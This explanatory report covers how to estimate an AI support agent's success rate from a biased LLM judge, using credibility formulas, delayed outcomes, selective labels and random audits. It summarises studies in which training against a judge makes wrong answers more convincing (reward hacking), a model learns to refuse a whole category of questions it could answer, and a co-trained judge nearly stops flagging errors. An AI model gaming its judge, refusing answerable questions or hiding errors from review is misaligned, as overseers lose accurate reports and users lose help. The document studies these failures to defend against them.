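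Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when training changes the model and not just its instructions. Small Qwen3 models answered school maths questions and judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers the judge had accepted. After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers to new questions, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

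Zhou also gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Judges from other developers, which had no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers. Llama's rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy didn't grow, so rewarding approval was the cause. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs, which suggests that exploitation is likely but not certain.

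Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the models answer without extended reasoning, to leave many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge's bias can't exceed $1-p$, because its pass rate can't exceed 100%. When the models reasoned at length and got 84% of answers right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was nine points, within the limit of 16.

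A company can run into this problem without training on the judge's scores. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one the judge scored highest. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 20 percentage points for a single program and 59 for the best of 16. The share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Choosing among many versions of a support agent by judge score could inflate the winner's score in the same way.

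Zhou found a defence for the maths questions, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On the coding task, the same change made a small judge slightly worse, since most of its own solutions were wrong. Support conversations are harder still, because they usually have no single answer that a judge could work out first.

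### What a trained model carries to new tasks

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of a judge's errors a model carries over to tasks it wasn't trained on. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Either a judge or an answer key decided whether an answer was correct. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0.

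Errors about single answers mostly did not spread to new questions. One artificial grader rewarded a fixed, random 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The model had memorised individual answers that the grader rewarded.

Doubts about a whole category did spread to questions the model hadn't been trained on. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model answered 12 of them correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. It still knew most of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

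To show that these 12 verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those 12. Llama refused 31% of the capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five shared the doubt.

The damage didn't show in the overall figures. Models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, about the same as the 26.6 withheld by models whose grader had rejected answers at random. But the strict judges had concentrated the refusals in a few categories. In the credibility formula, this kind of error belongs to the judge spread $\tau^2$ rather than the average bias $b$. A support agent could similarly learn to refuse one kind of refund request while its overall success rate looked normal, and only the outcomes of those requests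 would reveal it.

The finding about single answers seems to conflict with Zhou's, since Zhou tested the models on new questions and still found a large effect. The results probably differ because a convincing way of presenting an answer works for any question, while a particular wrong answer works for only one. Yue and Vance found that features of form do carry over, since a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. The judge's errors on the training tasks are therefore a poor measure of its errors elsewhere, so a company should measure $b$ on tasks that the agent didn't train on.

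### Setting K after training

Suppose the support company trains its agent on the lenient judge's verdicts. The agent still solves 65% of problems, but the share of failures that the judge passes rises from 50% to 90%. The judge now passes 94% of conversations, so its bias grows from 0.15 to 0.29, and the best $K$ drops from 10 to 2.7.

The table shows the typical error if the company keeps the $K$ it estimated before training. The last column is for a judge whose bias used to be only 0.05 and is now also 0.29.

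| Known outcomes | Outcomes only | Old K of 10 | Old K of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.262 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.140 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

An outdated $K$ does little harm if the judge was already poor, because the company never gave that judge much weight. It does far more harm if the judge was good, nearly tripling the error at 100 outcomes. A good record before training is also little assurance of a good one afterwards. Of the three Qwen judges whose frozen copies Zhou tested, the one that accepted the fewest wrong answers before training (44%) accepted the most afterwards (93%).

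Correcting the judge with fresh outcomes would still give an unbiased estimate. But the squared correlation between the lenient judge's verdicts and the outcomes falls from 0.30 to below 0.02, so using the judge now reduces the number of labels the company needs by less than 2%.

The limit on the bias gives the company a cautious value to use straight after training. If the judge passes everything, $b = 1-p$, and since the outcome variance is $p(1-p)$,

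$$K = \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The judge is then worth fewer than two measured outcomes for an agent that solves 65% of problems, and 19 for one that solves 95%. The company can start $K$ at this value and raise it again if new outcomes agree with the judge.

Detecting a rise in bias from 0.15 to 0.29 takes about 46 outcomes, because the standard error of their average is 0.07, half the size of the change. The agent as a whole collects that many in less than three days. A version with six outcomes a month needs almost eight months, and by then the company has probably retrained it.

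### Judges that fall behind

Companies often fine-tune a small model to act as a judge by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges evaluate answers from newer models. They trained three base models, with three methods each, on answers to olympiad-style maths problems. These answers came from older language models that solved 17–26% of the problems. The judges were then asked to pick the correct answer from pairs written by newer models, which solved 42–50%.

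All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The drop doesn't seem to be simply because the newer answers were harder to judge. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than the old judges were, and eight of the nine new judges did better on the newer answers than on the older ones.

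The newly trained judges were about as accurate on the older models' answers as the judges trained on those answers, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Continuing to train old judges on newer answers also reduced one judge's loss of accuracy from 5.5 points to 2.9 and nearly eliminated the loss for the other two judges tested.

New questions were a bigger problem than new models. Singh and colleagues found that 17 of 18 judges did worse on unfamiliar questions than on questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points. A support company that launches a product might therefore need to check its judge even if the agent stays the same.

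These are drops in accuracy on paired answers, so they don't show whether a judge's bias would go up or down. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* suggests it would go up, since its unchanged judges accepted a larger share of failed work from stronger agents. But stronger agents also fail less often. If the success rate of the lenient judge's agent improves from 65% to 90% and the judge passes 70% of failures instead of half, the judge's bias falls from 0.15 to about 0.04.

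### Judges that improve

A judge can also improve, because the company trains it further or replaces it with a better one. Then any fixed schedule that phases the judge out discards its information just as that information becomes more useful. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies when to keep using a cheap source of evidence that improves with use. In its setup, a learner has to find the best of several options and can evaluate each one with either a cheap judge or an expensive, accurate check.

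Earlier methods consult the judge until chance error in its average score falls below a threshold, then switch to the expensive check. Lu and colleagues add one step before the switch. The upper limit on the judge's bias falls as the judge improves, so if a few more judge scores would lower it enough, the learner collects them first. The extra scores for each option can't cost more in total than one expensive check.

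Lu and colleagues simulated a choice among four strategies for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A correct label cost 500 times as much as a judge score. The judge improved with use, but a bias of 0.05 remained. They measured regret weighted by the cost of each evaluation, so lower is better.

| Method | Judge keeps a bias of 0.05 | Judge's bias shrinks towards zero |
|---|---|---|
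| Stay with the judge a little longer | 4,023 | 143 |
| Same method without the extra step | 5,201 | 658 |
| Correct labels only | 5,083 | 2,711 |

If the judge's bias persists, shifting slowly has only a modest advantage. That advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because it was about 560 to 620 in the paper's separate comparison of matched runs, roughly half the gaps in the table. Relying on the improving judge alone gave a regret of 6,808, because the last 0.05 of its bias remained however much it was used. Shifting slowly has a much larger advantage if the bias shrinks towards zero.

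To use the method, a company must also know the limit on the judge's bias in advance, and it rarely does. The simulated judge improves each time the learner consults it, but a real judge doesn't improve just from being asked for another score, so someone has to supply correct labels.

Lu and colleagues also trained a real judge on increasing numbers of labelled examples. Its average gap from the true success rates fell from 0.18 with 32 examples to 0.03 with 1,024, and further training brought little consistent improvement. If we treat those gaps as the judge's typical error and use the support agent's outcome variance, $K$ rises from about 7 to about 225.

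The company can also estimate the agent's success rate by averaging the 1,024 outcome labels. This estimate has a standard error of 0.015 and is more accurate than the trained judge's. If the company needs only one success rate, it should use this average. Training the judge makes sense if the company will reuse it for many later versions of the agent that have few outcomes of their own.

Once the judge has improved, including its old scores in the average adds bias. Suppose the judge's bias after $n$ scores is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The average of all its scores then has about twice its current bias, because it includes the early, more biased scores. Scoring takes little compute, so the company can have the improved judge rescore stored conversations and discard the old scores.

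Rescoring also lets the company estimate a new $K$ the same day, if it already knows the outcomes of 600 stored conversations that were not used to train the judge. It compares those outcomes with the new judge's scores. If the company retrains the agent, it has to wait for the outcomes of conversations the new agent has handled before it can estimate $K$ again.

### When the success rate moves

So far the agent's true success rate has stayed constant. If it drifts, the company has to decide how quickly to discount older outcomes.

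The actuarial paper *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters* (Mahler, 1990) studies this problem with baseball data, treating 16 major-league teams as insurance clients and their defeats as claims. The same teams played about 150 games a year from 1901 to 1960, which makes the record unusually clean. The teams clearly differed in quality. If they had all been equally good, about 95% of them would have lost between 49% and 51% of their games over the 60 years, but only three of the 16 did.

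Each team's quality also changed. Mahler divided every team's record into five-year periods and tested whether one constant rate could explain them all. For every team, the probability of differences this large arising by chance was below 0.2%. He then measured how closely the teams' results in one year matched their results in another.

| Years apart | Correlation, National League | Correlation, American League |
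|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A baseball team's record from ten years earlier contained almost no information about its current quality. If teams' quality had stayed constant, the correlation between their records in two seasons would have been the same however far apart the seasons were. A support company could run the same test on monthly success rates for its different groups of tasks. The drift may not follow a simple pattern, though. In baseball, the correlation rose again at gaps of 15 to 20 years, for reasons Mahler couldn't explain.

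Jones and Gerber (1975), in *Credibility Formulas of the Updating Type*, had already worked out how to weight old evidence when the underlying risk drifts. Their estimate moves part of the way towards each new result:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-Z)\times\text{old estimate} + Z\times\text{newest outcome}.$$

Here $Z$ is the weight on the newest outcome alone, not on all outcomes together. Suppose the true success rate changes by a random amount between one measured outcome and the next, with variance $q$. Let $U$ be the variance of the company's error just before a new outcome arrives. The best weight on that outcome is

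$$Z = \frac{U}{U+\sigma^2}.$$

Using the outcome reduces the error variance to $U(1-Z)$, which equals $Z\sigma^2$. The true rate then drifts, which adds $q$, so the variance before the next outcome is $Z\sigma^2 + q$.

Without drift, $Z$ falls towards zero and every past outcome counts equally, as in Bühlmann's formula. With drift, Jones and Gerber prove that $Z$ settles at a level above zero. At that level, the variance is the same before each outcome, so

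$$Z = \frac{Z\sigma^2+q}{Z\sigma^2+q+\sigma^2},$$

and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{Z^2}{1-Z} = \frac{q}{\sigma^2}.$$

If $q/\sigma^2 = 0.01$, then $Z$ is 0.095. The newest outcome gets 9.5% of the weight, the one before it 8.6%, and one from 20 outcomes earlier 1.3%. The error variance after each update is $0.095\,\sigma^2$, the same as for an average of 10.5 fresh outcomes, and a longer record of past outcomes does not reduce it further.

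For the support agent, a ratio of 0.01 means that the true rate typically moves by nearly five percentage points between consecutive measured outcomes. That would be absurdly fast for an agent with 20 outcomes a day. With six outcomes a month, the rate would typically move by about 12 points a month, which is fast but possible if engineers keep rewriting the agent's instructions.

A new release is more like a jump than a drift, but the same reasoning applies. The company adds the variance of the jump once, at the release. Suppose it has 600 outcomes from the old version and a rewrite typically changes the success rate by ten points. The old record's variance was $0.2275/600$, or 0.0004, and the jump adds 0.01. As evidence about the new version, the old record is therefore worth

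$$\frac{0.2275}{0.0004+0.01} \approx 22$$

fresh outcomes. If rewrites typically change the rate by only five points, it is worth 79. Either figure is better than discarding the old outcomes, particularly when the new version will get only six of its own each month.

A company can estimate the new version's success rate by adding the change in the judge's score to the old version's rate. This works if the judge's bias is the same for both versions, because the bias then cancels out. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the company trained the new version against the judge. In Zhou's main experiment, this method would have shown an improvement of 22 points, when accuracy had fallen by about one point.

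### Estimating the drift from data

The formula requires $q$, and actuaries have usually used judgement to choose how fast to discount old years. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* estimates the rate from the data, together with the credibility weight and the average the weight is set against. On the commercial car insurance results where the standard Bühlmann–Straub model had failed for small accounts, this lowered the slope between actual and predicted results from 4.0 to 1.0, the ideal. Across all accounts, the prediction error over two held-out years fell by 25%, with a 90% interval from 7% to 42%.

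Discounting old years explains only part of that gain, because the new model also changed how the weight depends on account size. A version of the old model with separate fixes for each problem came within 2.5% of the new one overall. But adding the discount as a separate step made predictions for small accounts worse, and estimating everything together avoided this. On a second type of insurance, all the models performed about equally well.

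The estimated discount varied a lot with account size. Each year counted 0.13 times as much as the year after it for large accounts, 0.84 times for mid-sized accounts and 0.60 times for small ones. Jones and Gerber's formula explains why older years should count least for large accounts. A large account's latest year contains little chance variation, so there is less need to average it out with older years. Size alone doesn't explain why older years counted more for mid-sized accounts than for small ones.

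A company should likewise expect to discount old outcomes at a different rate for each of its estimates. Suppose an agent's true success rate typically moves by five percentage points a month. With 600 outcomes a month, the whole record is at most as informative about the current rate as 234 fresh outcomes, which take about 12 days to collect. With six a month, it is at most as informative as 24, which take four months to collect. A single monthly discount rate would be too slow for the first estimate or too fast for the second.

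Estimating the drift takes a long record. According to *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, accounts with only one earlier year provide almost no information about how much to discount older data, and five or more years are preferable. A company whose agent is three months old will have to guess the rate or use one from an older product.

### The weight a judge keeps

Drift changes the answer to how far the judge's weight should fall. With a stable success rate, outcomes pile up and the judge's weight $K/(n+K)$ approaches zero. With drift, the record is never worth more than about $1/Z$ fresh outcomes, so the judge's weight never falls below

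$$\frac{K}{K+1/Z}.$$

In the example with $q/\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the record is worth about 10 outcomes, so a judge with $K = 10$ keeps about half the weight indefinitely.

This assumes that the judge scores conversations from the agent's current version each time, so that its prediction reflects changes in the agent. It also assumes that the company keeps the judge's prediction separate from the running average of outcomes and blends the two only when it needs an estimate. If the company fed each blended estimate back into the running average, it would count the judge's prediction repeatedly.

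The next table uses the slower drift of five points a month.

| Outcomes a month | Record is worth at most | Lenient judge keeps (K ≈ 10) | Better judge keeps (K = 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 outcomes | 30% | 79% |
| 60 | 74 outcomes | 12% | 55% |
| 600 | 234 outcomes | 4% | 28% |

For the version with six outcomes a month, outcomes alone can never bring the typical error below 0.098. Adding the lenient judge lowers that limit to 0.082, and adding the better judge lowers it to 0.044. Phasing out the better judge completely would more than double the error, and waiting for more outcomes wouldn't bring it back down.

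With either judge, about 0.04 of the judge's bias stays in the estimate permanently. The company could reduce this by using outcomes to correct the judge, as long as the bias drifts more slowly than the success rate. It could then reasonably give old outcomes more weight when estimating the bias than when estimating the success rate.

The judge can keep this weight only while its errors stay the same size. If the company trains the agent on the judge's scores, the cautious value of $K$ for an agent that solves 65% of problems is 1.9. At six outcomes a month, the judge's lasting weight would then be 7%, no matter how good the judge was before.

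## What goes wrong when outcomes are rarely observed

A company can lack useful outcomes for three reasons. The failures it worries about may be so rare that its checks miss them, its results may take months to arrive, or it may learn the outcomes of only the cases its AI judge approved. More checks will eventually catch rare failures, and late results will arrive if the company waits. Neither helps if the company sees only approved cases, because more outcomes from those cases just make it more certain of a wrong estimate.

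### Failures too rare to see

Suppose one in 10,000 of the support agent's actions does serious harm, such as deleting the wrong customer's account, and the judge predicts one in 100,000. The judge's bias is −0.00009 and the outcome variance $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001, so

$$K = \frac{0.0001}{0.00009^2} \approx 12{,}300.$$

Measured outcomes should get half the weight only after staff have checked 12,300 actions. If staff check 1% of actions, the agent will have performed 1.23 million actions by then.

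Those checks contain only 1.23 failures on average, and there is a 29% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, the observed failure rate is zero, and blending it with the judge's prediction gives an estimate of one in 200,000. That estimate is twenty times too low, whereas the judge's prediction alone was ten times too low.

| Failures found in 12,300 checks | Probability | Blended estimate |
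|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 | 36% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 3 or more | 13% | 1 in 7,900, or higher |

The formula still minimises average squared error, but squared error is a poor guide to rare harms. A judge that predicted one failure in 1,000, ten times the true rate, would have a $K$ of only 123. The judge that predicts a tenth of the true rate has a $K$ a hundred times larger, because its absolute error is smaller. Even a judge that always predicted zero failures would have a $K$ of about 10,000, because zero is close to the true rate of 0.0001.

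A company that finds no failures should therefore report an upper limit as well as an estimate. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ checks is about $e^{-np}$, which drops to 5% when $np = 3$. With 12,300 clean checks, the company can rule out rates above one in 4,100 with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out one in 10,000. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 25% of that rate, it would need to find about 16 failures, which would take about 160,000 checks.

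### Pooling related groups

Combining the records of related agents, products or regions gives a company more evidence about rare failures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, by Doyeon Jang, does this for Waymo's driverless cars in four American cities. It uses data on about 116 million miles without a human driver and on 648 crashes that happened between June 2025 and April 2026 and were reported to the US road safety regulator. These include crashes that were not the car's fault.

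The table shows what the standard Bühlmann–Straub model makes of these records. Rates are crashes per million miles, and the average is 5.59.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

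These weights imply a $K$ of about 56 million miles, or roughly 310 crashes at the average rate. $K$ is so large because Jang estimated the chance variance from differences between quarters and software versions within each city. Austin's record therefore counts for little, although the average rate would have produced only 41 crashes there.

Jang's full model works with the logarithm of the crash rate:

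$$\log \lambda = \beta_0 + \text{road conditions} + \text{city} + \text{version} + \text{city-version combination}.$$

On a log scale, an estimate ten times too low is as wrong as one ten times too high. In a simplified version with only city effects, the weight on a city's own record is approximately

$$Z = \frac{N}{N + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of crashes and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the log rate across cities. The weight now depends on failures seen, not on miles driven. If a company used this rule for a judge that was typically wrong by a factor of ten, a single observed failure would get 84% of the weight. The approximation is rough for such small numbers and breaks down at zero, so a company with few failures needs the full Bayesian calculation.

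That calculation also shows how far a clean record should lower an estimate. Jang's forecast for Boston, where the model had no crash data, has a median of 1.18 crashes per million miles and a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. A first million miles without a crash would lower the median to 0.55. In Denver, where the forecast is less uncertain, it would fall only from 0.98 to 0.65. (These medians seem to leave out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the rate by about six, so they illustrate the updating and not the likely rates.)

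Pooling can produce poor predictions when the groups differ. Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, and a single rate for all cities did far worse than models that let cities differ. Applying the combined rate of the other three cities to Phoenix predicts about 345 crashes, but Phoenix had 134. Using a single rate for every city is complete pooling, although the paper presents this result as an improvement over no pooling.

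Jang also used street maps, population data and records of human drivers' crashes to measure how similar cities are, so that the predictions for each city would give more weight to data from similar cities. This did not improve the predictions, and simulations suggested that detecting a benefit reliably would take about 12 cities. Phoenix and Austin scored 0.91 for similarity, where 1 means identical, yet they had the lowest and highest crash rates. Part of that gap may come from an error in Austin's mileage, which Jang estimated from the city's share of all past miles.

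A support company could easily miss such a difference. Suppose it pools ten products with 1,000 checked actions each. Nine cause harm once in 20,000 actions, and the tenth once in 2,000. The pooled rate is about one in 10,500, or about a fifth of the tenth product's rate. The checks have a 61% chance of finding no failure in that product, so its own record would probably give the company no reason to treat it separately.

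### Results that arrive late

Insurers often have to estimate the cost of a year's accidents before they have received all the claims. In 1972 the actuaries Ron Bornhuetter and Ron Ferguson published a method that uses the claims reported so far and keeps the original forecast for the part still to come:

$$\text{estimated total} = \text{reported so far} + (1-g) \times \text{original forecast}.$$

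Here $g$ is the share of claims that insurers usually know about by this stage, based on earlier years.

Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 billing problems in January. Customers whose problems remain unsolved eventually complain again, but some take six months. The judge predicts 200 failures. After two months, the company has received 140 complaints. In the past, 40% of failures had surfaced by that point, so the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is $140 + 0.6 \times 200 = 260$ failures.

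The company could also ignore the judge and scale up the complaints, which gives $140/0.4 = 350$ failures. This is the true number if the agent solves 65% of problems. The worst choice is to count every silent customer as satisfied, which gives 140 failures and a success rate of 86%. The next table covers the same 1,000 problems, assuming complaints arrive exactly as in the past.

| Months | Share of failures surfaced | Complaints so far | Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate | Residual bias |
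|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 200 | 15 points |
| 1 | 20% | 70 | 230 | 12 points |
| 2 | 40% | 140 | 260 | 9 points |
| 4 | 80% | 280 | 320 | 3 points |
| 6 | 100% | 350 | 350 | 0 |

The method is a weighted average, because $140 + 0.6 \times 200$ equals $0.4 \times 350 + 0.6 \times 200$. The weight on outcomes is $g$, regardless of the number of conversations. For the lenient judge after two months, the weight that minimises squared error would be 97% with 1,000 conversations and 15% with six. The method's weight of 40% is right for about 22 conversations. The method therefore follows a fixed schedule based on the age of the cases, and it suits small groups better than large ones.

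The advantage of the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is that it depends less on how fast failures surface. If half of January's failures surfaced within two months, the company would have 175 complaints. Scaling up would give an estimate of 438 failures, 88 too many, while the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate would rise only from 260 to 295.

Using only finished cases is also a mistake. After two months, the only billing problems with a final result are the 140 failures, so the success rate among finished cases is zero. In *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version of this problem in insurance, where models that learn only from settled claims are biased towards claims that settle quickly. Their model also learns from open claims by revising its estimate for each one as new information arrives. It was competitive with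 standard methods on synthetic data.

In the same study, training for accuracy on individual claims led to underestimates of the total cost, because a few large claims account for much of it. Giving costly claims more weight in training corrected this. A company that adds up the harm from its agent's failures could have the same problem if a few failures cause most of the harm.

### Early metrics for slow results

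A company can also replace a late outcome with an early measurement that predicts it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*. Their data came from 200 of Netflix's A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. The tests compared 1,098 new versions with existing ones. The researchers predicted a metric's 63-day average from its first 14 days and checked whether the prediction would have led to the same conclusion as the actual average.

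The early prediction agreed with the full measurement on whether an effect was statistically significant in about 95% of cases, according to the paper. But 79% of the versions had no statistically significant effect after 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The 95% also seems slightly too high. The early prediction found significant effects for about 13.5% of versions and the full measurement for 21%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5%.

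The launch figures are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the early prediction, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with such a benefit and none that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed successes, while two-week tests would allow up to four times as many tests. Some agreement was inevitable because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

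Early effects can also reverse later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who largely agreed that such reversals are rare. Changes to content quality were among the exceptions. When Facebook removed quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. Early versions of a metric also work badly when the outcome is an infrequent event, such as booking a trip. The experts concluded that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", which few platforms run often enough to learn which early metrics to trust.

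Sometimes the main metric is available during the test but too noisy to show small effects. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives a formula for combining it with a more sensitive proxy. The company launches a version if a weighted average of the two measured effects is significantly above zero. The best weights are approximately proportional to

$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

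$\Sigma$ describes how the true effects on the two metrics varied and moved together in past tests, and $\Gamma$ is the part of $\Sigma$ that involves the main metric. $\Omega$ is the noise from individual users, $n$ is the number of users per version, and $z$ is the threshold for significance. As $n$ grows, the noise term vanishes and the main metric gets all the weight. With the values in Chou's main simulation, where the true effects have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per version and 11% at 20,000.

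Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. Clicks got all the weight in tests with fewer than about two million users per version, 52% at five million and about 10% at 25 million. Blending the two metrics gave a higher expected return than using either alone at every size, but Chou calculated those returns with the same model that chose the weights. In simulated tests, relying on the proxy alone was more likely to lead to launching versions that had no effect on the main metric as the tests got larger.

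A support company could use the judge's score as the proxy and the rate of solved problems as the main metric. It then needs to know whether past changes that raised the judge's score also raised the rate of solved problems, which it can learn only if it has kept the results of many tests.

Early metrics that agree with the long-term outcome overall can also mislead within particular groups of users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) used simulated tests built from advertising and video data. The best early metrics matched the direction of the overall long-term effect in at least 97% of tests. Within individual groups of users, they pointed against that overall effect 13% of the time in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Some of those reversals may be noise in small groups. The high overall agreement is also weak evidence, because nearly every test had a positive long-term effect, so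 always launching would have done just as well.

### When only approved cases have outcomes

Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 refunds and the judge approves 700 of them. The company later learns whether each approved refund was correct, but the 300 rejected refunds are never issued, so they have no outcomes.

| | Refund correct | Refund wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 630 | 70 | 700 |
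| Judge rejects | 120 (unseen) | 180 (unseen) | 300 |

Of all the drafts, 75% were correct, and the judge assessed 81% of them correctly. In the cases the company can see, both figures were 90%. The judge wrongly rejected 120 customers' refunds, but the company has no record of these errors. A stricter judge could look even better, because it would approve fewer wrong refunds and the company still wouldn't see its extra rejections.

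As outcomes accumulate, credibility weighting moves the estimate towards 90%, which is further from the truth than the judge's own approval rate of 70%.

When a decision determines which outcomes are observed, researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a lender, which sees repayment only for the loans it makes, and a court, which sees reoffending only among people it releases on bail. Lenders have long tried to use accepted applicants to infer how similar rejected applicants would have behaved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), tests by Crook and Banasik in 2004 found that the assumption behind this method holds only under narrow conditions.

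Without further assumptions, the company can say only that the success rate is between 63%, if all 300 rejected drafts were wrong, and 93%, if all were right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only if selection is random among cases with the same recorded facts and every kind of case has some chance of selection. A human decision-maker may break the first condition by acting on unrecorded information. The company can record everything an AI judge is given, but the judge breaks the second condition if it always rejects a certain kind of draft, because the company never learns how those drafts would have turned out.

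Randomly assigning drafts to judges with different rules helps, because one judge may approve a draft that another would reject, and its outcome can then be observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and shows its strengths and limits. Random assignment can't provide outcomes for drafts that every judge rejects.

### Random audits

A more reliable repair is to have staff check a random share of the rejected drafts. If each has a 10% chance of an audit, staff check about 30 and find that about 12 were correct. Each audited draft stands for ten rejected ones, so the estimate is $(630 + 12 \times 10)/1{,}000 = 75\%$. In general,

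$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 for a correct draft and 0 for a wrong one, $S_i$ is 1 if the company learns the outcome, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that it does. Approved drafts have $\pi_i = 1$ and rejected ones 0.1. Since $S_i/\pi_i$ averages 1, the estimate is unbiased, but the company has to know the probabilities and none of them can be zero.

The large weights increase the variance. Auditing at random adds

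$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,Y_i^2,$$

which here depends only on the 120 drafts that the judge wrongly rejected.

| Audit rate for rejected drafts | Drafts checked | Weight of each | Typical error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 100 | 10.9 points |
| 5% | 15 | 20 | 4.8 points |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 150 | 2 | 1.1 points |

At an audit rate of 10%, the company knows 730 outcomes, but its estimate is only as precise as one from 148 randomly chosen drafts. It should use 148 as $n$ in the credibility formula. The judge's approval rate is off by five points, so $K$ is 75 and outcomes get 66% of the weight, compared with 91% if the company used 730.

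A prediction for each case can reduce the variance, as in prediction-powered inference. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a version that allows for unequal audit probabilities,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[m_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right],$$

where $m_i$ is the predicted chance that case $i$ is correct. If the company predicts 0.4 for every rejected draft, the error added by a 10% audit falls from 3.3 points to 2.5. Bad predictions again add noise but no bias, provided that the company makes each one without using that case's outcome.

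The paper tested this approach on four partly simulated agents. Correcting the judge with error rates from other agents' records produced estimated success rates that were off by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look decisive causes a separate error. In 200 simulated series of up to 3,000 cases, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of series. The paper's wider intervals, designed for continuous monitoring, did so in 99.5%, but they require the agent to stay unchanged during the audit.

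### Screening with random review

Random audits can also discourage a judge from misreporting during training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a cheap AI judge flags answers it rates as wrong. A more expensive reviewer, such as a person, then checks every flagged answer and a random share $\rho$ of the rest. The scheme chooses which unflagged answers to check only after the answer and the judge's decision are final, and neither the model nor the judge can see the choice.

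Every answer therefore still has at least a probability $\rho$ of review, so a judge can't hide errors by flagging nothing. In one of their experiments, which trained a model and a judge together without random review, the judge had almost stopped flagging by the middle of training because correct answers had become common and the rewards gave it little incentive to keep looking for errors. In one check, it raised no flag 99.7% of the time.

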